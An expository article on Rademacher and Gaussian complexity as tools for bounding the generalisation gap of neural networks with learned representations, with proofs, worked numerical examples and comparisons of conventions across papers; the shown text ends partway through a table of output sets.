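# Rademacher and Gaussian complexity in generalisation bounds for learned neural-network representations

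## Learned representations and complexity measured by random noise

Rademacher complexity and Gaussian complexity measure how rich a class of functions is. Statistical learning theory uses them to bound a trained model's error on new data. Both measure how closely the best function in the class matches random noise, with one random number drawn for each training example. Rademacher complexity uses random signs, and Gaussian complexity uses normal variables. A class that matches noise well can also match chance patterns in the training data, so a low training error from such a class is weak evidence of low error on new data.

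Neural networks make the problem harder because a network learns its own features. The last layer of a classifier is usually a linear rule applied to a vector that the earlier layers compute, and training fits those layers and the rule to the same examples.

### The model and its generalisation gap

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015) write a model with a learned representation as f(h(x)) in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*. The representation h, also called the feature map, turns an input x into a vector of r numbers, and the predictor f turns that vector into an output. Training picks h from a class H and f from a class F.

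The split between h and f can fall at any layer. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, put it at the last hidden layer, which gives r = 512 for ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) point out in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* that the split matches a common practice, in which engineers take a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and retrain only the final layers on a new task.

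The training sample consists of n pairs (x_i, y_i) drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A loss function compares the output f(h(x)) with the correct answer y and returns a number between 0 and 1. The generalisation gap is the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on the training sample. A model that misclassifies 2% of its training images and 9% of new ones has a gap of 7 percentage points.

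Most of the theory also requires a limit on how sharply functions can change. A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all u and v. For a predictor, this means that a small change in the representation cannot cause a large change in the output. The plain error count, 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, is not Lipschitz, because it jumps between 0 and 1 when the output changes sign. The usual substitute is the ramp loss. If the label y is +1 or −1, the product y·f(h(x)) is positive exactly when the output has the correct sign. The ramp loss is 1 when this product is zero or less, falls linearly to 0 as the product rises to some margin γ, and is 0 beyond that. It has Lipschitz constant 1/γ and is never less than the error count, so a bound on the ramp loss also bounds the error rate.

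### Why a learned representation needs a bound for all of H

If a single model is fixed before the sample is drawn, its n training losses are independent draws whose mean is the expected loss, so their average tends to be close to the expected loss. By Hoeffding's inequality, the gap between the two is at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.012.

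The argument fails when the model is chosen by its performance on the sample. Suppose there are 20 training examples with coin flips for labels, and H contains 1,000 yes/no features, each an independent coin flip on every example. On new data, every feature agrees with the label half the time. Yet with probability above 99%, the best of the 1,000 agrees with at least 16 of the 20 training labels. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each feature individually but does not apply to the best one, because that feature was selected using the same 20 examples.

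The classical remedy is to bound the largest gap over all pairs of h in H and f in F. This uniform bound covers whichever pair training returns, regardless of how training finds it. But the bound depends on the richness of the whole class, including representations that training would never choose.

A representation fixed beforehand avoids most of this. If h comes from other data, the vectors h(x_1), …, h(x_n) are independent r-dimensional inputs, and the bound only has to hold for every f in F. In Tripuraneni and colleagues' analysis, the number of examples a new task needs grows with the complexity of F alone when a good representation is available, whereas learning the task from scratch requires a number that grows with the complexity of the combined class, which can be far larger. Maurer and colleagues study many tasks that share one h. Their bound has a separate term for the error from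 estimating the representation, and this term shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

The other way around the difficulty is to use held-out data, as Göring and colleagues do to certify error rates on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. With a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, they classify each image by a vote among its nearest neighbours in the representation. A standard concentration bound on a held-out fifth of the data then certifies an error of 20.1%, against a measured 18.0%. When ResNet-18 is trained on CIFAR-10 itself, they must retrain it with parts of the data left out and add two terms to the bound, one for disagreement between the network and the nearest-neighbour rule and one for disagreement between the retrained and full networks. The certified error is then 8.0 percentage points above the test error. The comparison is loose because the first certificate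 covers the nearest-neighbour rule and the second covers the network, but the extra terms arise only because the representation depends on the data.

### Output sets, random signs and normal variables

A uniform bound requires a measure of the size of a function class. On a given sample, we can base this measure on the functions' outputs rather than their number, since H and F are usually infinite. The output set of a class F on the points x_1, …, x_n is the set of all vectors (f(x_1), …, f(x_n)) with f in F. Two functions that agree on all n points contribute the same vector. In the definitions that follow, F can be any class of real-valued functions, including predictors, whole models f(h(x)), or the losses of those models.

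The lecture notes *Rademacher Complexity* (Sutherland, 2025) illustrate the output set for two training points and linear predictors with bounded weights. If the two inputs are far apart, some predictors have a high loss on both, some a low loss on both, and some a high loss on only one, so the loss vectors fill a large region of the plane. If the inputs nearly coincide and have the same label, every predictor has almost the same loss on both, so the loss vectors form a thin strip along the diagonal. The same class of predictors can therefore overfit much less on the second pair of points than on the first.

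The empirical Rademacher complexity measures the size of the output set with independent signs s_1, …, s_n, each +1 or −1 with probability one half:

$$\hat{R}_S(F) = \mathbb{E}_s \, \sup_{f \in F} \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i f(x_i).$$

The supremum (the largest value, or the limit of the largest values) comes inside the expectation, so the best f may differ from one sign pattern to the next. "Empirical" means that the sample S stays fixed while the signs vary. Averaging over samples as well gives the expected Rademacher complexity, R_n(F). Gaussian complexity has the same form, with independent standard normal variables g_i in place of the signs:

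$$\hat{G}_S(F) = \mathbb{E}_g \, \sup_{f \in F} \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i f(x_i).$$

Geometrically, both formulas average how far the output set extends in a random direction. The signs give only directions towards the corners of a cube, while normal variables make every direction equally likely. The two values differ by at most a factor of order log n.

A representation produces r numbers for each input, so its complexity needs a separate random variable for each point and each coordinate. With h_k for the k-th coordinate of h, the vector-valued Rademacher complexity is

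$$\hat{R}_S(H) = \mathbb{E}_s \, \sup_{h \in H} \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{r} s_{ik}\, h_k(x_i),$$

and normal variables g_ik give the Gaussian version, which is the one Tripuraneni and colleagues use. For ResNet-18 on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the double sum has 25.6 million terms. The factor in front remains 1/n, with no division by r. If the class allows each coordinate to vary freely of the others, the vector-valued complexity is therefore the sum of the r coordinate complexities, as Maurer (2016) notes in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*.

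Papers define these complexities differently, so comparing their constants requires care. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, multiply the sum by 2/n and take its absolute value. If F contains −f along with every f, the absolute value changes nothing and their complexity is exactly double the one given here. Otherwise it can be more than double. Maurer omits the factor 1/n, and *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions* (2021) uses 1/√n instead. The absolute value came from older work in probability, and Maurer recounts that learning theorists later found they could do without it in most applications. Some papers still use it, including *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026).

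### A case small enough to do by hand

Three functions have the outputs a = (1, 1), b = (1, −1) and c = (−1, 1) on two sample points. The two random signs, s_1 and s_2, have four equally likely patterns. For each pattern, the table gives ½(s_1 f(x_1) + s_2 f(x_2)) for every function and the maximum over the three functions.

| Signs (s_1, s_2) | a | b | c | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
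| (+1, −1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, +1) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The empirical Rademacher complexity of the class is the average of the maxima, (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. With function a alone, the four entries are 1, 0, 0 and −1, and the complexity is 0. With a and b it is 0.5. A fourth function with outputs (−1, −1) would match the last pattern and raise the complexity to 1, the maximum for functions with values of ±1. The Gaussian complexity of the same three functions is about 0.68. In Bartlett and Mendelson's convention, the Rademacher complexity is 2, more than twice 0.75, because the absolute value counts function a as a perfect match for the pattern (−1, −1), where it is wrong on both points.

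A single function fixed in advance has zero complexity at any sample size because, on average, it agrees with random signs as often as it disagrees. Its training loss also doesn't overestimate or underestimate its true loss on average. If the definition used the absolute value of the correlation with the random signs, even a single function would have positive complexity.

### What large and small values mean

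For functions with values of ±1, a complexity of R means that if someone replaced the labels with coin flips, the best function in the class would get, on average, a fraction (1 − R)/2 of them wrong. In the example, R = 0.75 and the fraction is one eighth, because three of the four patterns allow a perfect fit and the last forces one mistake in two. When R is near 1, the class can fit almost any labelling of these points, so a good fit to the real labels proves little. If R is near 0, even the best function does little better than chance on random labels, and a good fit to the real ones is unlikely to be luck.

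The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states that a class with low Rademacher complexity generalises well. "Generalises" here must mean that the generalisation gap is small. In the basic theorem, the gap is at most twice the expected complexity of the losses, plus a term for the confidence level. A class with a small gap can still have a high error rate, since the training loss may itself be high.

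A complexity bound controls only overfitting, and does not show whether H contains a representation that suits the task. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with arithmetic modulo 19. Someone observes that an unknown function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The straight lines a₁x + a₀ form a class of 361 functions, one of which fits, and it predicts that 0 goes to 0. The cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ form another class of 361, one of which also fits, and it predicts that 0 goes to 9. Both classes are small, and the observer cannot tell from their size which one contains the true function.

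### Origins, and the improvement on VC dimension

Before 2000 the standard measure of richness was the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, whose main paper on the subject appeared in 1971. It is the largest number of points on which a class of yes/no functions can produce every possible labelling. If it equals d, the generalisation gap for n sample points is at most a constant times √(d/n), apart from a term for the confidence level. The definition allows any points and the bound holds for every distribution of the data, which makes the bound pessimistic for the one distribution a learner faces. In the extreme case where all n sample points coincide, a class of ±1 functions produces at most two output vectors, all +1 and all −1. For n = 100 its Rademacher complexity is then at most about 0.08, whether d is 5 or 5,000.

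*Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* (Koltchinskii, 2001) gives further reasons why VC bounds are loose. Their constants are not the best possible, and the VC dimension of some classes of neural networks is unknown, so an upper bound has to be used instead. The paper proposes computing the random-sign quantity on the training data and using it as the complexity penalty when choosing among classes. Koltchinskii in 1981, Pollard in 1982 and Giné and Zinn in 1984 had introduced random signs to the study of empirical averages, but as a device inside proofs. The 2001 paper was new in treating the resulting quantity as a statistic that could be calculated, and it showed that calculating it amounts to training on randomly relabelled data.

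Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, studied the largest difference between a function's error on the first half of the sample and its error on the second, which can be found by flipping the labels in one half and training as usual. Koltchinskii and Panchenko, in *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning* (2000), mention an early comparison by Lozano in which Rademacher penalties chose among classes of intervals better than both VC penalties and cross-validation (testing on held-out parts of the data). The result is encouraging, but it covers only one small problem.

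Bartlett and Mendelson then proved general error bounds using Rademacher complexity and treated Gaussian complexity alongside it. They showed that the new bounds are never much worse than the VC bound, because both complexities are at most of order √(d/n), even when d is the VC dimension on the sample points alone. They also showed that one sample and one draw of the random signs give a good estimate of the Rademacher complexity. For functions with values between −1 and 1 and n = 10,000, a single draw falls within 0.06 of the expected complexity, on their scale, with probability about 98%.

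For each draw of the noise, computing the supremum means finding the best match to the noise over the whole class, which is a hard optimisation problem for the classes people care about. Bartlett and Mendelson avoided this problem by bounding the complexity of a composite class by the complexities of its simpler parts. Their examples include two-layer neural networks.

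## How random signs bound the generalisation gap

The standard theorem on Rademacher complexity covers any class F of functions with values in [0, 1]. In the main application, each f in F is the loss of one model, viewed as a function of a data point z = (x, y). With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent points, every f in F satisfies

$$\mathbb{E} f(z) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(z_i) \;\le\; 2R_n(F) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

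The left side is the generalisation gap of one model. The proof bounds the largest gap in the class, written Φ(S) for a sample S. It first shows that Φ(S) rarely exceeds its mean by much, then that this mean is at most 2R_n(F).

A thought experiment in *Mathematics of Data Science* suggests why random signs appear in generalisation bounds. It estimates how much a model overfits by splitting the sample into two halves at random and subtracting the model's average loss on one half from its average loss on the other. Each of the n losses has a coefficient of +2/n or −2/n in this difference, depending on its half. A random split therefore amounts to drawing the signs at random, except that equal numbers must be positive and negative.

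### The largest gap stays close to its mean

McDiarmid's inequality (1989) applies to a function of n independent variables when no single variable can change its value much. If replacing the i-th variable can change the value by at most c_i, then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the function exceeds its mean by at most √(½ ln(1/δ) Σc_i²).

Replacing one training point changes one term in each average loss. Since the losses lie between 0 and 1, every model's gap moves by at most 1/n, and so does the largest gap. With c_i = 1/n, the inequality gives

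$$\Phi(S) \le \mathbb{E}\,\Phi(S) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The last term is exactly what Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single model fixed in advance, so it does not depend on the size of the class. Choosing a model from the class affects the bound only through the mean of Φ(S).

Sutherland proves McDiarmid's inequality by revealing the data points one at a time and tracking the function's conditional mean given the points revealed so far. Revealing point i changes this mean by an amount that lies in an interval of length at most c_i. Hoeffding's lemma then bounds the exponential moment of that change by exp(λ²c_i²/8), and multiplying these factors over all n points gives the tail bound.

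### A second sample and the swap

The mean of Φ(S) still contains the unknown expected loss. To remove it, imagine a second sample S′ = (z′_1, …, z′_n) from the same distribution. It is often called a ghost sample, because nobody collects it. The expected loss of f is the mean of its average loss on S′, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Phi(S) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{S,S'} \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(z'_i) - f(z_i)\bigr).$$

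The inequality holds because f can be chosen separately for each ghost sample on the right, whereas on the left a single f is used for the average over all of them.

Now consider a single pair, z_3 and z′_3. They are independent draws from one distribution, so exchanging them leaves the joint distribution of the two samples as it was. The exchange turns f(z′_3) − f(z_3) into its negative, for every f at once, and does nothing to the other n − 1 differences. Toss a coin for each pair and exchange the two points on tails. The mean of the supremum stays the same, but each difference now carries a random sign:

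$$\mathbb{E} \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(z'_i) - f(z_i)\bigr) = \mathbb{E} \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\bigl(f(z'_i) - f(z_i)\bigr).$$

This step is called symmetrisation. It uses random signs because swapping two points multiplies the difference between their losses by −1, and leaving them in place multiplies it by +1. A normal variable could take values such as 0.3 or −1.7, which no exchange of points can produce.

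The last step separates the two samples. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the right side is at most the mean supremum of (1/n)Σs_i f(z′_i) plus the mean supremum of (1/n)Σ(−s_i)f(z_i). Each of these equals R_n(F) because −s_i has the same distribution as s_i, so the right side is at most 2R_n(F), which completes the proof.

The factor 2 cancels for classifiers with outputs ±1. The error on an example is (1 − y·f(x))/2, so the class of losses has exactly half the complexity of the class of classifiers. The gap is therefore at most the complexity of the classifiers plus the confidence term. Bartlett and Mendelson treat this case separately.

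### Conditions and variants

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) checked this argument by computer in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, using Lean, a language for proofs that a machine can verify step by step. Most of the inequalities were already known on paper, but the formal version added a precise statement of a condition that textbooks tend to leave implicit, which is that the supremum must be a proper random variable. Over an uncountable class it may not be, and its mean is then undefined. Sonoda and colleagues first prove the theorem for countable classes, then extend it to classes whose functions depend continuously on parameters from a space with a countable dense subset. These include networks with real-valued weights, continuous activation functions and a continuous loss.

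The two-sided theorem bounds the absolute value of the gap, so its complexity also includes an absolute value. According to *High-Arity Rademacher Complexity and Uniform Laws of Large Numbers* (2026), the complexity of a class F with the absolute value equals the complexity, without it, of the class containing every f in F and its negative −f. The two-sided theorem is therefore the one-sided theorem applied to this larger class.

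For most purposes the one-sided form is enough. As Ebtekar and colleagues point out, a guarantee for the trained model needs a uniform bound only on how far expected loss can exceed training loss. How far training loss can exceed expected loss matters for just one fixed function, the one with the lowest expected loss in the class, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds it. If training finds the function with the lowest training loss, its expected loss is then within 2R_n(F) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) of the lowest in the class.

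R_n(F) is an average over samples from an unknown distribution, so nobody can compute it from data. The empirical complexity avoids this. It too changes by at most 1/n when one point changes, and McDiarmid's inequality shows that R_n(F) exceeds it by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), except with probability δ/2. This error enters the theorem twice because of the factor 2. Adding the confidence term for Φ(S), also at level δ/2, gives

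$$\mathbb{E} f(z) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(z_i) \;\le\; 2\hat{R}_S(F) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.041, against 0.012 in the version with R_n(F).

### Removing the loss by contraction

The theorem requires the complexity of the losses, but it is usually easier to calculate the complexity of the models' outputs. Scalar contraction, due to Michel Ledoux and Michel Talagrand, connects the two. Let F now be a class of real-valued models, and let φ_1, …, φ_n be functions of one real variable, each with Lipschitz constant L. Then

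$$\mathbb{E}_s \sup_{f \in F} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\varphi_i(f(x_i)) \;\le\; L\;\mathbb{E}_s \sup_{f \in F} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i f(x_i).$$

The functions φ_i may differ from point to point, which is necessary because the loss on the i-th example depends on its label y_i as well as on the output.

The proof removes the φ_i one at a time. Take L = 1, fix every sign except s_1, and write A(f) for the rest of the sum. Averaging over the two values of s_1 gives

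$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sup_{f,\,f' \in F}\bigl[A(f) + A(f') + \varphi_1(f(x_1)) - \varphi_1(f'(x_1))\bigr].$$

By the Lipschitz condition, the difference of the two φ_1 terms is at most |f(x_1) − f′(x_1)|. Swapping f and f′ does not change A(f) + A(f′), so we can take f(x_1) to be the larger output and drop the absolute value. This leaves the average over s_1 of the supremum with f(x_1) in place of φ_1(f(x_1)). Repeating the step for the other points proves the inequality.

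For a loss with Lipschitz constant L and values in [0, 1], the gap is therefore at most 2L·R_n(F) plus the confidence term, where F is the class of models. If the definition of R_n includes an absolute value, Bartlett and Mendelson need φ(0) = 0 and a constant of 2L instead of L, which doubles the complexity term. The argument also requires each φ_i to take a single number as input, so a function of a whole representation vector needs a different inequality.

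### From signs to normal variables

Gaussian complexity enters the theorem through one further inequality:

$$\hat{R}_S(F) \le \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\hat{G}_S(F).$$

d'Orsi, Nasser and colleagues (2022), in *Higher degree sum-of-squares relaxations robust against oblivious outliers*, give a short proof. Write each normal variable as its sign times its magnitude, g_i = s_i|g_i|. The sign and the magnitude are independent, and the magnitude has mean √(2/π), about 0.80. For fixed signs, Jensen's inequality states that the mean of the supremum over random magnitudes is at least the supremum with every magnitude at its mean. Hence

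$$\hat{G}_S(F) = \mathbb{E}_s\,\mathbb{E}_{|g|} \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i |g_i| f(x_i) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_s \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\, f(x_i) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\hat{R}_S(F).$$

The inequality that d'Orsi and colleagues state is correct, although the last line of the printed proof omits the factor √(2/π). The constant in the inequality is the best possible, because the two sides are equal for a class of ±1 functions that can produce every labelling of the sample. Such a class has Rademacher complexity 1 and Gaussian complexity √(2/π).

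In the theorem, 2R becomes √(2π)·G, or about 2.51 G. Since 2R is never more than this, replacing the signs with normal variables can only weaken the bound. The replacement is still useful because Gaussian processes have comparison theorems with no equally simple counterpart for signs. Bartlett and Mendelson use one of them, Slepian's lemma, for functions with several outputs. The reverse inequality, which bounds G by R, has a factor that grows with the logarithm of n. The July 2026 preprint of *Mathematics of Data Science* prints both inequalities with R and G exchanged.

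### A fixed representation with a linear predictor

Suppose a representation h is fixed before the sample is drawn, with ‖h(x)‖ ≤ 1 for every input x. The predictors are the linear functions w·h(x) with ‖w‖ ≤ 5. The loss takes values in [0, 1] and has Lipschitz constant 1, like the ramp loss with margin 1. Let n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

For a given draw of signs, the best w points in the direction of the vector Σs_i h(x_i), so the supremum is (5/n)‖Σs_i h(x_i)‖. By Jensen's inequality, the mean length of this vector is at most the square root of its mean squared length. When we expand the square, the products s_i s_j with i ≠ j have mean zero and drop out, which leaves Σ‖h(x_i)‖². This is at most n, so

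$$\hat{R}_S \le \frac{5}{n}\sqrt{n} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.05.$$

Contraction with L = 1 gives the same bound for the losses. The generalisation gap is at most 0.10 + 0.012, or about 0.112, with probability at least 95%. A model with an average ramp loss of 0.05 on the training data then has an error rate of at most 16.2% on new data.

The same calculation works for normal variables, because it uses only independence, mean 0 and variance 1. The Gaussian complexity is therefore also at most 0.05, but the factor is now √(2π) instead of 2, so the bound becomes 0.125 + 0.012. For this class, using normal variables makes the complexity term about a quarter larger without any benefit.

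The estimate of 0.05 is fairly sharp. If the 10,000 vectors h(x_i) have length 1, the complexity of the linear class is exactly 0.05 when they are orthogonal and about 0.04 when they are all equal. The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates r, so 512 features and 5 million features give the same bound as long as the norms are the same.

The margin has a much larger effect. With a margin of 0.1, the ramp loss has Lipschitz constant 10, the complexity term rises to 1.0, and the bound is vacuous. The empirical version can tighten the bound when the vectors are short. If the root mean square of ‖h(x_i)‖ on the sample is 0.5, the complexity term falls to 0.05, and adding its larger confidence term of 0.041 gives a bound of 0.091.

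Ebtekar and colleagues show that small weights do not in themselves make a predictor safer. Adding one fixed function f_0 to every member of a class leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged, since the extra term Σs_i f_0(x_i) has mean zero and does not affect which member is best. The set of predictors with weights within distance 5 of a fixed vector w_0 therefore has the same complexity as the set within distance 5 of zero, however long w_0 is. The radius of the set matters rather than its centre w_0, which could be the weights of a model trained earlier on other data.

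### The error of treating a learned representation as fixed

The same bound can be badly wrong if we train a network, freeze its features and apply the bound to the last layer on the same data, because the calculation does not account for how h was chosen. Suppose the labels are coin flips, no input ever occurs twice, and H contains every map into vectors of length at most 1. Training can pick a unit vector e and set h(x_i) = y_i·e on each training input and h(x) = e everywhere else. With w = 5e, the output on each training example is 5y_i, so the training loss is zero. On new data the output is always 5 and the label is −1 half the time, so the expected loss is ½. The true gap is therefore 0.5, but the calculation for a fixed representation still gives 0.112.

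The proof fails at the swap when h depends on the sample, because exchanging z_3 and z′_3 changes the data on which h was trained. This may change the representation, and with it the losses at all the other points, so the exchange no longer amounts to one change of sign. The step that uses McDiarmid's inequality has a similar problem, because one new training point can alter all n terms of the average instead of only one.

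A correct application takes the supremum over H as well as over the predictors. In this example, the combined class can produce a loss of 0 or 1 on each training point independently, so the complexity of its losses is ½. The bound is then at least 1, which is vacuous, as expected for a class that can memorise anything. The other simple fix is to learn h on half the data and fit w on the remaining 5,000 examples. The theorem then applies to those examples and gives a bound of 0.141 + 0.017.

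Some work keeps the learned class and adds a term for its dependence on the data. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*, do this for classes that change little when one training point changes, and their bound combines a measure of that stability with a Rademacher complexity adapted to such classes. Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets*, let the training algorithm draw the class at random from a distribution that depends on the sample. For losses in [0, 1], their bound on the average largest gap is

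$$2\hat{R}_S + 6\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

with the complexity averaged over the drawn classes. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the algorithm's distribution over classes lies from a reference distribution chosen without the data. If the two agree, KL is zero, and the bound is the classical one with a confidence term twice as large. In the linear example, the bound reaches 1 once KL exceeds about 450. That is a small allowance for a network that fits millions of weights to its sample, though the actual value depends on the algorithm and on how well someone chose the reference distribution.

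### How much symmetrisation loses

Symmetrisation also works in reverse. Let D be the mean of the largest absolute gap in the class, and let R be the expected complexity of the losses with the absolute value. For losses in [0, 1],

$$\tfrac{1}{2}R - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}} \;\le\; D \;\le\; 2R.$$

The lower bound is the desymmetrisation inequality, which Dupuis and colleagues use with these constants. The proof subtracts the mean from each f, inserts a ghost sample, and undoes the swaps to show that the centred class has complexity at most 2D. Putting the means back adds at most 1/√n, because the average of n random signs typically has size 1/√n. If R = 0.05 and n = 10,000, then D lies between 0.02 and 0.10.

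The method therefore bounds uniform deviation tightly, up to a constant factor and a term of order 1/√n. When R is large, a typical sample will have some function in the class whose training loss is far from its expected loss, and every valid two-sided uniform bound must allow for that gap. If the bound is vacuous for this reason, sharper constants will not help, and a useful bound requires a smaller class or an argument about the particular function that training returns.

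The lower bound applies to the absolute gap, however, and the one-sided gap can be far smaller. Suppose the inputs have a continuous distribution, and consider all models that misclassify some finite set of inputs and are right everywhere else. Each has an expected error of zero, so its training error can't be lower than its expected error, and the largest one-sided gap is zero. Yet the models can misclassify any subset of the sample, so the complexity is ½ and the theorem gives a bound of at least 1. Uniform convergence can also fail where learning succeeds. Ebtekar and colleagues list known constructions in multiclass classification, mean estimation with missing data, and very high-dimensional linear models.

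### Estimating the complexity from one draw of signs

McDiarmid's inequality also implies that one draw of signs is enough for a good estimate, as Bartlett and Mendelson showed. When the losses lie in [0, 1], flipping one sign changes the value of the best match by at most 2/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, a single draw is therefore within √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) of the empirical complexity. This margin is 0.027 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, and averaging ten independent draws reduces it to below 0.009. *Sharper convergence bounds of Monte Carlo Rademacher Averages through Self-Bounding functions* (2020) proves that such averages converge considerably faster than the standard bound above implies, and gives versions of the bound that can be computed from the data alone.

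Computing the empirical complexity requires finding the function in the class that best matches the random signs. For linear predictors with bounded weights this is trivial, because the supremum is the length of one vector. For a class of networks, it means finding the allowed weights that best fit random labels. That problem isn't convex, and gradient descent gives no proof that the solution it finds is the best one. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* notes that computing the empirical complexity is NP-hard for some classes, so no known algorithm solves every case in a practical amount of time.

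An incomplete search also makes the estimate too low, along with any bound based on it. For example, the optimiser might stop at a match of 0.3 when other weights reach 0.6. A poor fit to random labels may therefore reflect a weak optimiser rather than a small class. A guarantee needs an upper limit on the supremum, which for networks has to come from inequalities about their structure.

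## The logarithmic gap between Rademacher and Gaussian complexity

The cost of replacing random signs with normal variables in a generalisation bound depends on the output set. For every class F of real-valued functions and every sample of n points,

$$\hat{G}_S(F) \;\le\; \sqrt{2\ln(2n)}\;\hat{R}_S(F).$$

The factor grows slowly with n. For some classes, the ratio of Gaussian to Rademacher complexity comes close to this factor, while for others the two complexities are nearly equal or the Gaussian one is slightly smaller.

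### Pulling out the largest magnitude

The proof starts, like that of R̂ ≤ √(π/2)·Ĝ, from g_i = s_i|g_i|. Hold the magnitudes fixed at some values a_1, …, a_n and average over the signs alone:

$$A(a_1,\dots,a_n) = \mathbb{E}_s \sup_{f\in F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,a_i f(x_i).$$

As a function of any one a_i, this is convex, because it is an average of suprema of linear functions. It is also even, because −s_i has the same distribution as s_i. A convex even function never decreases as its argument moves away from zero, so raising every a_i to the largest of them, M, cannot lower A. Once all the magnitudes equal M, that number comes out of the sum and leaves M·R̂. Averaging over the magnitudes gives

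$$\hat{G}_S(F) \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_i |g_i|\bigr]\;\hat{R}_S(F).$$

We still have to bound the expected maximum. M is the largest of the 2n variables g_i and −g_i, so for any λ > 0 the mean of e^{λM} is at most 2n·e^{λ²/2}. By Jensen's inequality, the mean of M is at most ln(2n)/λ + λ/2. Setting λ = √(2 ln(2n)) gives the stated factor.

*Exercise 5.5* (2021), a worked solution to a textbook problem, reaches the same result by scalar contraction, since multiplication by |g_i|/M is Lipschitz with constant at most 1. Neither proof requires the class to contain −f along with f. Some versions of the argument have an unnecessary factor of 2. For symmetric noise of magnitude at most h, d'Orsi and colleagues get 2h times the Rademacher complexity because they use a form of contraction with constant 2. Bednorz and Latała (2013), in *On the boundedness of Bernoulli processes*, state contraction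 with constant 1 for any output set, which reduces the bound to h times the complexity. The inequality also holds when the complexity is defined with an absolute value, since this is equivalent to adding −f to the class for every f.

### A logarithm or its square root

Bartlett and Mendelson give a weaker comparison, which they credit to Nicole Tomczak-Jaegermann (1989), in which Ĝ is at most C ln n times R̂ for an unspecified constant C. The square-root version is now standard. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (Kur and Bizeul, 2026) justifies it in one line, using Jensen's inequality and the bound on the maximum of n normal variables. The table compares the two factors with the exact mean of the largest magnitude among those variables.

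| Number of random variables | Mean of the largest magnitude | √(2 ln(2n)) | ln n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 13.8 |
| 25,600,000 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 17.1 |

Bartlett and Mendelson list rules for the Rademacher complexity of a transformed class, including scalar contraction and a rule for sums of classes. They say that several of these hold for Gaussian complexity with an additional factor of ln n, the cruder factor from their comparison lemma. This factor is avoidable, since contraction holds directly for normal variables with constant 1, as d'Orsi and colleagues record, and the rule for sums needs only the triangle inequality.

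Generalisation bounds of this kind typically fall as 1/√n, so an extra factor of c in the bound requires about c² times as many examples. Suppose a Rademacher bound reaches some target at n = 10,000, and the Gaussian bound is larger by the full factor √(2 ln(2n)). The squared factor is about 20 at n = 10,000 but grows with n, so the Gaussian bound reaches the target at about 263,000 examples. If the factor is instead C ln n with C = 1, the Gaussian bound reaches it at about 2.1 million. These worst-case figures leave out the constant √(π/2) and the confidence term.

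For a representation with r coordinates, the output set lies in rn dimensions, so the factor becomes √(2 ln(2rn)). The last row of the table is for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with r = 512 and n = 50,000. Including the 512 coordinates raises the factor only from 4.8 to 6.0.

### Three output sets

The bound allows a ratio of up to 4.5 at n = 10,000, but the actual ratio depends on the shape of the output set. Three standard shapes show the range. In the rest of this section, R and G without hats omit the normalising factor 1/n, which does not affect their ratio.

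| Output set | Best match to a noise vector | R | G | G/R at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube: every coordinate between −1 and 1 | Sum of the noise magnitudes | n | about 0.80n | 0.80 |
| Euclidean ball: squares sum to at most 1 | Length of the noise vector | √n | just under √n | 1.00 |
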